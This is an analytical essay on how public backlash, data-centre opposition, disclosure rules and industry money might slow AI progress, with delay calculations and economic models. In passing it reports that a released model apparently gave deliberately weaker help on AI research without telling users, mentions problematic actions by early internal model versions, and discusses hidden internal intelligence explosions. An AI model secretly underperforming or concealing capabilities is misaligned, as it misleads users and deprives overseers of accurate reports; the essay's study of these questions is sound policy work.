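On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Towns that hold such votes are likely to be already angry about a project, so the result exaggerates how hostile the average town is. An October poll is better evidence of wider opinion, and in it 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

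The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and a Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose. Their support for construction may not be why they lost, because if many of them were Republicans, they would have done badly in a Democratic landslide anyway. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, accepts that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

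Several newly elected state officials can act sooner than Congress. Ruddock lists three governors-elect who have called for a pause: Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine. Texas and Georgia matter far more to AI companies than Maine does. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) reports that Hinojosa's proposal would exempt projects already under construction. Democrats also took control of the Georgia commission that regulates utilities.

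Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). This condition would turn anger about electricity bills into pressure for general AI regulation. It could also make the moratorium very long, since Congress would first have to agree on what counts as safe.

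Other Democrats have less ambitious plans. Pallone wants rules on pollution, siting and prices first, and threatens a moratorium if he can't get them. In July, neither of the party's leaders in Congress endorsed a moratorium. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes two further bills. The GRID Savings Act would make data centres that need at least 150 megawatts cover the grid costs they cause, and the bipartisan GRID Act would keep new data centres of 20 megawatts or more off the grid.

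Charging data centres more for electricity would slow AI much less than refusing them permits. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site would spend about $530 million a year on electricity. A 50% surcharge would add about $260 million a year, which is small next to the tens of billions it costs to build the site and fill it with chips.

A national moratorium on data centres looks unlikely before 2029. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto a ban. Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that the Republican who now chairs the House energy committee remains firmly opposed to a ban.

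Two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100 was on track to lose more than $2 trillion in value, partly because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would stall data centre construction. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters story in the Korea Times, also mentions higher interest rates and doubts about the return on AI spending. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028. Morgan Stanley called the sell-off excessive and expected about five gigawatts to be delayed until 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

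### How far slower construction moves a date

A simple calculation shows roughly what cuts of this size would do to a forecast. It rests on four assumptions:

- Without opposition, the leading company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year.
- Better software triples what the company gets out of each unit of compute every year.
- AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute that the company has at the start of 2028.
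- From then on, opposition removes a fixed share of the compute the company would have added.

Without opposition, effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year. AGI takes ln(1,000)/ln(7.5) = 3.4 years and arrives in mid-2031. If opposition blocks 30% of the compute that would have been added, compute grows from 100 to 205 in a year, rather than to 250. Effective compute then grows 2.05 × 3 = 6.15-fold a year, and AGI takes 3.8 years.

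Researchers also need compute for experiments, so software may improve more slowly as well. The last column of the table assumes that when the growth rate of compute falls by 10%, the growth rate of software falls by 5%.

| Cut in added compute | Delay if software is unaffected (months) | Delay if software slows too (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in 2028 only | 1 | 2 |
| 30% every year | 4 | 8 |
| 50% every year | 9 | 16 |
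| 100% every year | 34 | 110 |

UBS's 30% is the share of capacity at risk, some of which may still be built, so even the top row may be too pessimistic about 2028. The leading AI companies could also outbid others for the data centres that do open. A delay of years would require a near-complete halt, and its length would depend mostly on how heavily software progress relies on new compute, which nobody knows well.

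If AI takes over much of AI research, software could improve faster, and limits on compute could then delay AGI less. If software improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, a complete halt to new compute would delay AGI by 11 months instead of 34, assuming software progress didn't depend on that compute.

The delay also applies almost entirely to later dates. Nomura expects permitting trouble to affect projects planned for 2028 more than those due in 2027, because most of the 2027 projects already have approval. This gives little reason to change the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but a forecast of AGI in the mid 2030s has to allow for many years of restrictions. The speed hazard in the ten-step example had the opposite effect, since brakes delayed the fast world more.

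Nervous lenders could shorten the response lag. Smaller data centre companies such as CoreWeave depend on borrowing, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record after the election. These companies might cancel projects planned for 2027 even if no council has refused them.

### Building elsewhere or using less

Companies will move some of the blocked projects. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every very large cloud company was considering building outside the United States (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). If restrictions removed 30% of additions every year but companies immediately replaced half of that abroad, AGI would come two months late instead of four.

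A data centre moved abroad would also be delayed, since the new site needs its own permits and power. Denmark and Finland already have more proposals than their grids can serve, and other countries have moratoriums. Moving within the United States is easier, but each state that blocks data centres pushes more projects into the others, whose residents may then object.

Companies can also get more compute from the sites they have. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. If companies kept replacing old chips with new ones, compute could grow by about that much each year without extra power. A complete ban on new sites would then delay AGI by 17 months instead of 34, again assuming software is unaffected.

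### A brake that comes early

Opposition to data centres can start years before AGI because companies have to reveal their plans when they apply for permits and a grid connection, well before the chips arrive. The application gives opponents a date, a place and an official to lobby, whereas they may get no such warning of a harmful model.

Nobody involved has to understand AI either. A planning board that knows nothing about how models work can still judge whether a town has enough water. This makes opposition to data centres a more dependable brake on AI progress than one that requires the public to recognise dangerous capabilities. But it can slow a harmless model as much as a dangerous one, and there is no reason to expect it to strengthen as AGI approaches unless construction also speeds up.

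The coalition against data centres could split. Residents who mainly want lower bills may drop their objections if companies pay for the grid, build their own power stations or share the tax revenue. People who oppose AI itself would still object, but they may be too few to win a vote on zoning. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would keep the two groups together by making construction wait for AI safety laws. Pallone's plan could separate them by settling the dispute over costs first.

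## What the public can see of frontier AI

Most triggers for a brake on AI progress require somebody to notice what AI can do, though opposition to data centres does not. People notice the AI they use, read about or lose work to, but a company may have a much stronger model that only its own staff have seen. A trigger function for public backlash should therefore use visible capability as its input, rather than the capability of the strongest model.

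### Visible capability and the gap

Let F(t) be the capability of the strongest model in any laboratory at time t, and V(t) the level that the public knows about. If the public learns of each advance after a lag of L years, then V(t) = F(t − L), and the hazard of a brake is

λ(t) = f(V(t)) = f(F(t − L))

where f is any trigger function, such as a threshold or an S-curve. The gap F − V is roughly L times the speed of progress. It widens when progress accelerates, even if companies release models as promptly as before. The lag also varies between people. A programmer who pays for the newest model has a shorter one than somebody who tried a free chatbot two years ago.

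In the fast world of the ten-step example, each step takes six months. Suppose visible capability lags the frontier by one year, and the public turns against AI when visible capability reaches the fifth step. By then the frontier is at step seven, so AGI is three steps, or 18 months, away.

Now suppose progress accelerates. The sixth step still takes six months, but each later step takes 30% less time than the one before. When the public reacts, 2.4 steps remain and AGI is less than five months away. If each later step instead takes half as long as the one before, AGI arrives 11 days before the public reacts.

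| Progress after the fifth step | Steps left when the public reacts (one-year lag) | Months until AGI (one-year lag) | Months until AGI (six-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 18 | 24 |
| Each step 30% shorter | 2.4 | 5 | 11 |
| Each step 50% shorter | 0 | AGI has arrived | 6 |

Governments also need time to act. If they order a halt to training six months after the public reacts, a one-year lag means the order comes in time only under steady progress. With a six-month lag, it would also come in time in the 30% case, though with less than five months to spare.

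The lag also weakens the speed hazard, which depends on faster progress provoking a stronger reaction. In the 30% case, the public reacts to steps that take six months, while steps at the frontier already take about three.

### How long companies used recent models before release

The release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, is unusually well documented. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but offered it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. The general public first got access to a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

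The system card Anthropic published in April runs to more than 200 pages and describes the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as well as problematic actions by early internal versions. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that AI was not yet compressing two years of progress into one. Anyone who read the card knew roughly what the company had been using since February, but people who judge AI by trying it had to wait until June.

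OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The 105-day delay for Mythos was shorter, but it would equal 210 days at Anthropic's earlier pace, slightly longer than the GPT-4 delay, if the doubling of pace that METR estimated in November had already happened by the spring.

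For other models, outsiders often have to infer that there was any internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper since updated, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release.

The gap may since have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The public would then never get to try the strongest models, though it could still hear about them, as it did when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

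### What widens the gap

A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to get ahead of its rivals. In *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and 20% expected public release. One interviewee thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it, which would also make the original harder for competitors to copy.

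Progress can also be too specialised for most people to notice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from broad capabilities that affect the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while the AI most people use improves at its usual pace. A trigger function for regulation or backlash would miss this acceleration if it were based on job losses or chatbot quality.

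Safeguards can hide these research skills even in a released model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with protections that send questions on some topics to a weaker model. At first, Fable 5 also gave deliberately less effective help with building advanced AI, without telling users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Until Anthropic changed this, outsiders who tested the public model on AI research would have underestimated what Anthropic's own researchers could do with the unrestricted version.

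Security is another reason for companies to keep secrets. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have good reason not to help attackers, but without the dates nobody outside the companies can calculate how far behind the public was.

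Even after a release, many people don't use the best model available to them. Willison (2025) quotes figures from OpenAI's Sam Altman on daily use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of ChatGPT users who used one on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

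Those who do use a better model may not notice much difference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that users did not consistently prefer models with extended thinking in everyday conversation. In an informal blind test described in VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because the participants were volunteers who posted their own results. But it fits Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's lead over earlier models grows with the length and complexity of the task, which means that someone asking for a recipe would see little of it.

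*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that progress can also go unnoticed because people's standards rise. The paper studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can reject both. Models improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average model from the end of the period would score about 78% against one from the beginning. Yet people rejected both answers in 20.6% of comparisons at the end, up from 19.4% at the start. For the same pair of models, the share of double rejections grew by about 1.7 percentage points a month.

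The voters could still choose the better of two answers, but outside such a website, people rarely see last year's answer next to this year's. If people's standards rise almost as fast as AI improves, AI can get much better without seeming much more impressive. This might help explain why American concern about AI levelled off after 2023. The study covers only chatbot answers, though, and an AI agent that completes a day's work is harder to overlook.

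### What narrows the gap

Product releases narrow the gap most directly because they let people test a model on their own work. In the experiments described earlier, seeing a model do their own job affected people's policy views more than general warnings did.

Disclosure laws give regulators more information than they give the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model. Neither specifies what developers should make public about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, which could let a company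 avoid reporting a system that its staff rely on every day.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report how their internal models score on tests of AI research after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also want companies to disclose how much of their internal computing goes to these models. Regulators and auditors would get the sensitive details, and the public would get summaries. They acknowledge that revealing how little humans supervise a model could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. That scrutiny could slow AI development, and the prospect of it gives companies a reason to keep their summaries vague.

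More disclosure could also calm the public. Charnock and colleagues expect it to increase trust when it shows that a company has good safeguards. Whether a safety report raises the hazard in a model should therefore depend on what the report reveals.

Outside evaluators can help the public learn about AI models before they are released. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact their own non-public information or quietly withdraw before approving its use. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

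The public can learn about a hidden model through leaks, without the company's consent. Suppose 300 employees know about the model and each has a 0.2% chance of going public in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 45% per month. Whistleblower protection, which SB 53 includes, might double each employee's chance of going public and raise the chance of a leak to 70%. If the company told only 30 people, the chance of a leak would be 11% even with that protection. Automating research could also make leaks less likely, because fewer people would need to know what the newest model can do.

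A leak can also reveal several advances at once, as the memo does in *AI 2027*. In the 30% case above, a leak that closed a one-year gap would reveal 2.6 steps of progress in a day. The public could react more strongly than if it had learned of each step separately, but there would be less time left to act.

### Could a laboratory finish first?

Leicht replies that companies can't hide their best models for long because investors will demand visible results. He thinks governments will too, because they are gambling on AI by giving it regulatory support. He doubts that secret cyberwarfare programmes or military projects alone would justify the cost. Anthropic's behaviour partly supports his argument. The company held back Mythos Preview but publicised its abilities, and released a similar model within four months. It has since listed on the stock market, so it has more investors to persuade.

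But investors want to see a valuable product, which doesn't have to be the company's best model. A company could sell a cheaper imitation of last year's model while using this year's for research. Leicht's argument is therefore a better reason to think the gap can't grow indefinitely than to think it will stay small.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion inside a company, in which AI rapidly improves AI without anyone outside detecting it. Whether this could finish before the company has to show its progress to the investors Leicht describes depends partly on how often it needs new money. Suppose it raises enough for 18 months at a time. Under steady progress, the last five steps in the example take 30 months, so the company has to show investors something before it finishes. If each step is 30% shorter than the one before, the five steps take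 17 months, and the company could finish without raising money again.

It also depends on whether acceleration requires ever more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or staff if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. The paper roughly estimates that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. Below the 15% threshold, companies need growing investment to keep accelerating, as Leicht assumes, but above it they could do so with their existing chips, and investors would have much less influence.

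### Officials who know more than voters

When companies brief officials privately, the officials can respond to models that voters have never heard of. After the recent cryptography discoveries, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government. On 2 December, without waiting for public pressure, the government publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption standards. The companies confirmed the reason three days later.

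However, they responded by strengthening defences without restricting AI development. The joint statement cites a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Officials also helped decide what the public would learn. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Officials who know about a danger may tell voters less about it to prevent panic.

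Private briefings could still matter a great deal if progress accelerates. Suppose public pressure creates a 20% annual hazard of a brake once visible capability reaches the fifth step. Officials, who learn of the frontier immediately through briefings, add a separate 10% annual hazard once the frontier reaches that step. With a one-year public lag and steady progress, the public contributes an expected 0.30 brakes before AGI and officials contribute 0.25. If progress accelerates as in the 30% case, the public contributes only 0.08 and officials 0.14, so officials matter more even though their annual hazard is half as large.

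Real briefings may be delayed. In the 30% case, the last two steps take three and a half months, so a quarterly summary could be almost two steps out of date before the next one arrives. Sarma and colleagues also warn that companies may be reluctant to share measures of how much AI research they have automated, partly because they fear regulation. The researchers expect outsiders who rely on indirect signs to get much less reliable answers.

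Officials who learn about a frontier model in a private briefing may still have little political reason to slow AI down. Voters can't punish a president for ignoring a model they don't know exists, and legislators outside the briefing have no reason to change their votes. A president who fears China's progress more than AI itself might respond by giving the leading laboratory more computing power. Private briefings seem more likely to produce security measures or an emergency order than a law, and a modeller should allow for the chance that the briefings speed AI up.

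## Economic dependence and industry influence

Officials who want to slow AI down have to contend with everyone who would lose from a slowdown. As models improve, they attract more users, investors and military customers, so this group grows. AI progress therefore makes a slowdown harder to impose, which is the opposite of the feedback Leicht describes.

A modeller can represent this resistance by multiplying the hazard by the share of political pressure that gets past it. In the ten-step example, suppose public pressure alone would produce a hazard of 2% at the first step, 4% at the second, and so on up to 20% at the tenth. If resistance blocks 10% of the pressure at the first step, 20% at the second, and so on up to 100% at the tenth, the hazard peaks at 5% halfway to AGI and then falls to zero. The expected number of brakes drops from 1.1 to 0.33.

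How much public pressure affects AI regulation also depends on what the regulation would restrict. A law firm that relies on today's models would fight a ban on using them, but it might not care about a limit on training new ones.

| Source of resistance | Protects existing models | Protects the building of new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Users and firms that rely on AI | Yes | Weakly |
| Savings, jobs and tax revenue from AI investment | Partly | Yes |
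| Lobbying by AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Military reliance | Yes | Yes, if a rival keeps building |

### Users, savings and jobs

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists developments that could leave governments no longer able to restrain AI. One is that the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on it. The immediate downsides of restraint then become more obvious, even if continuing without restraint would be more dangerous. Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse.

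Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25% of American workplaces already use AI, with rates above 60% in computing and publishing. Some uses, such as drafting emails with a chatbot, could be dropped tomorrow, but a company that has replaced its support staff with AI depends on it because it could not stop that quickly.

Investment gives another group of people something to lose. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI hardware investment in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. American GDP has grown by roughly $7 trillion since 2022, before adjusting for inflation, so the extra investment equals about a tenth of that growth. Its actual contribution is smaller, because companies import many of the chips and servers, and imports don't count towards GDP. The economist Jason Furman calculated a much higher share, 92%, for the first half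 of 2025, but he included all information-processing equipment and software and didn't subtract imports.

The stock market depends heavily on AI. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) describes a resolution that 13 House Democrats filed in October 2026. According to the resolution, AI-related stocks produced as much as 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since October 2022, and ten or fewer AI-linked companies are worth more than $27 trillion, over 80% of GDP. The sponsors are warning of a bubble, so they had a reason to pick striking numbers. Some of these companies would also still have large businesses without AI. Even so, a sharp fall in AI stocks would hurt many pension funds and savers.

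Data centres also provide jobs. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's estimate of construction jobs above trend has risen from 212,000 in June to 319,000. In November, when the country lost jobs overall, specialist contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800. These jobs end when construction does, so the workers have a greater stake in new data centres being built than in those already finished.

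Tax revenue depends more on existing sites. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. If new sites were banned, the county would keep most of that revenue for some years but lose the growth it may have planned on.

### Campaign money

AI companies can also use their money to influence elections. Much of this money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it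 $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors.

The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant financial backing from Anthropic. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for some kind of slowdown. These facts complicate Barnett's expectation that AI companies will lobby against restraint.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts their spending on the primary at $21.3 million. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not put an opponent of regulation in the seat.

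After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

Advertisements funded by AI super PACs often did not mention AI. Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such spending can win a politician's gratitude, but it does not improve voters' opinion of AI.

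Industry money can also frighten politicians. The AI networks copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC, Fairshake, helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown won a seat back in 2026 although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of the industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that they now have less reason to fear it.

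The industry could still try again with far more money. The $79 million, which includes spending by supporters of regulation, is about 1% of the $6.7 billion that OpenAI alone took in during the second quarter of 2026. Private lobbying may also work better than advertising, because it can change details of a bill that few voters follow. Barnett classes company influence as reversible, so a modeller could let it rise and fall with elections while users' dependence grows steadily.

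### Military reliance

Armed forces have a reason to protect both existing AI models and new ones. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that AI is moving into intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. An army that plans its operations with a model needs that model to keep running. Unlike an office that uses a chatbot, it also needs new models to keep up with its rivals.

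Military reliance on AI makes it much harder for one country to slow development alone, but could leave room for countries to slow down together, as in the deal in *AI 2040*. Verification would then be the obstacle, since governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to rule out negotiations and increase the pressure to build more advanced AI.

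Military leaders might also accept limits on AI development that exempt their own work. A government could stop companies from training larger models while continuing the work in a secret programme. Voters would think the work had stopped, and a forecaster who assumed the same would predict too late a date for AGI.

### Gradual disempowerment

Economic dependence on AI could eventually leave the public unable to slow its development. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through incremental AI progress, without any sudden takeover. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need weakens as AI takes over those roles.

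Income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so officials have a strong reason to keep people in work. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, regulation that slowed them down would threaten the budget. Unemployed voters would also have less to bargain with, because they couldn't strike and the companies could spend far more on campaigns. Workers' loss of economic influence could therefore weaken their political influence, even though they could still vote.

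*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, but a forecaster wants to know whether the public will interrupt it. Gradual disempowerment describes what could happen if a backlash fails or comes too late, and isn't independent evidence that a backlash will fail. So far, federal revenue still comes mostly from people, and the midterms suggest that voters can prevail despite the industry's spending.

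### What a limit on training would cost

A limit on training new models can leave existing ones running, which makes the dependence argument much weaker. Barnett proposes this kind of limit, partly to make it more politically acceptable. A hospital could keep using a current model to read scans, and the company that replaced its support staff with one could keep using it too.

Users might even gain at first. In the earlier example of a company that uses 40% of its compute for customers and 60% for research, halting all research would let the company devote 2.5 times as much compute to customers, and prices would probably fall. If users understood this, many would have no reason to oppose a development brake, however much they relied on AI.

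Separating the two kinds of brake only works while existing models are safe enough to keep using. Barnett argues that once a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well, which would hurt the people who relied on it.

Investors, unlike users, have paid for models that don't exist yet. Barnett notes that large investments, such as current data centre projects, assume continued progress. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion a year and investors want a 10% annual return. If they expect the profit never to grow, the company is worth $100 billion. If they expect it to grow by half each year for five years and then level off, the company is worth about $560 billion. A training ban that ended the growth would wipe out more than four fifths of the company's value without reducing its current profit.

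In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects a ban on building data centres to crash the AI market and pause the progress it funds. If that is right, restricting AI development would hurt savers and construction workers even if every chatbot kept working.

The example exaggerates the loss, however. Three quarters of American workplaces don't use AI yet, so a company could keep growing for years by selling its existing models to new customers. It would also save what it now spends on training. Companies that build data centres or make chips would lose more, since much of their business depends on the next model needing more hardware than the last.

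The people who would lose from a training limit are also fewer than the people who use AI. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-held shares. Paying each of the 319,000 extra construction workers $80,000 for a year would cost about $26 billion, less than 4% of the extra investment in AI hardware. So economic dependence probably protects new models less through ordinary voters than through investors and companies, who are better organised and have easier access to the president.

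### The market fall of autumn 2026

The fall in technology stocks in autumn 2026 is a first test of whether losses make politicians more protective of AI. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the midterms, it fell 5.5%, leaving it almost 12% below that record. The Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion that day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

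President Trump defended the data centre boom the next day (Mollman, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, 2026). The market's fall may have made him more vocal, but it didn't change his policy. He had already promised on 29 September, a week before the market peaked, never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

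Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which helps data centres get power by speeding up permits for large energy projects. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November, and the House 249–176 on 1 December. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), two critics of the industry, call it a covert bailout, one that supports struggling companies through looser rules instead of cash.

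The bill's timing fits their argument less well than it first appears, because four senators, two from each party, introduced it in September, before the fall. The bill would also make data centres pay about $35 billion more towards power lines over ten years than under current policy, according to a senator's office cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). That is small compared with what AI companies spend on hardware, but it would be an odd provision in a bill meant to rescue them.

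Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's better example is from 12 November, when the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House described this as an update to ageing rules, but they think it would protect AI developers from paying for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The announcement came after the fall, but no evidence shows that the fall caused it.

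Democrats don't seem to have become more protective either. The resolution with the stock market figures opposes any federal rescue of failing AI companies, and its lead sponsor, Greg Casar, wants a vote on it early in the next Congress. But the sponsors filed it a week before the market fell, so it doesn't show that losses made Democrats harsher. Both parties mostly kept the positions they already had. A clearer test would be a market fall while Congress was debating a limit on training, because lawmakers could then respond by dropping the bill.

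### Whether falling investment is a brake

The Korea Times reported that shares in the data centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October. They fell 12% and 15% respectively on 5 November, so most of the loss came on other days. Investors' fear of policy caused part of the decline since 6 October, and other factors such as higher interest rates also contributed.

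A fall in investment counts as a policy brake only to the extent that politics causes it. The rest of the fall belongs in a model's figures for compute growth, as a chip shortage would. If tighter financing removed 30% of the compute that the leading company would have added in 2028, the delay would be only one or two months, according to the earlier data centre calculation.

Fear of regulation can slow data centre construction even if the regulation never passes. Suppose investors see a 30% chance of a moratorium that would halve the value of a new data centre. Its expected value falls by 15%, and projects with a smaller expected profit margin than that are no longer worth building. A forecaster who lowers projected compute growth because investors have pulled back, and then adds the full delay from a possible moratorium, counts part of the delay twice.

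### Banks and alcohol

Some large industries have been harder to restrain than others. In 2008, American voters were furious with the banks, and on 29 September the House rejected a $700 billion rescue by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. Four days later, the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. Congress didn't pass its main law restraining the banks until July 2010.

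Lawmakers changed their minds because businesses and households needed the banks to keep working that week. A limit on AI training wouldn't create the same emergency, since payments, loans and chatbots would continue. A collapse of the AI companies' lenders might create one, and Congress could then rescue AI investment to save the financial system.

Alcohol was also one of the largest American industries, and before the First World War taxes on it supplied about 30% of federal revenue. The government still banned making and selling it from January 1920. The federal income tax, introduced in 1913, had given the government another source of money, and the war had turned opinion against the brewers, many of whom were of German descent. The ban ended less than 14 years later, during the Depression, when politicians wanted the jobs and tax revenue back.

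Prohibition banned new production but let people drink at home whatever alcohol they had bought before the ban, which made the law easier to accept at first. Those supplies eventually ran out, whereas people can keep using an existing AI model for as long as somebody keeps the computers running.

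## Models in which governments and firms choose how much to slow

Economists have built models in which governments or firms weigh benefits and drawbacks before deciding how cautious to be with a dangerous technology, much as politicians ended Prohibition once its drawbacks seemed to outweigh its benefits. The trigger function in these models follows from what the decision-makers want, what they know and what their rivals might do, so the modeller doesn't choose it in advance.

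The simplest of these models have a single decision-maker, a "planner" who wants the best for everyone and whom everyone obeys. They describe what governments should do if their assumptions hold. Models with rival decision-makers come closer to predicting what governments will do, because each side looks after its own interests.

### Richer societies buy more safety

In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, better technology raises both income and the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. The planner chooses x, the share they actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

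δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Because β is larger than α, the planner can reduce risk by holding consumption steady while technology improves. Once it is worth giving up anything for safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V

Here C is consumption, V is the value of civilisation's future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected harm from the extra risk. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while V rises towards a ceiling, so the planner must lower δ. Risk rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

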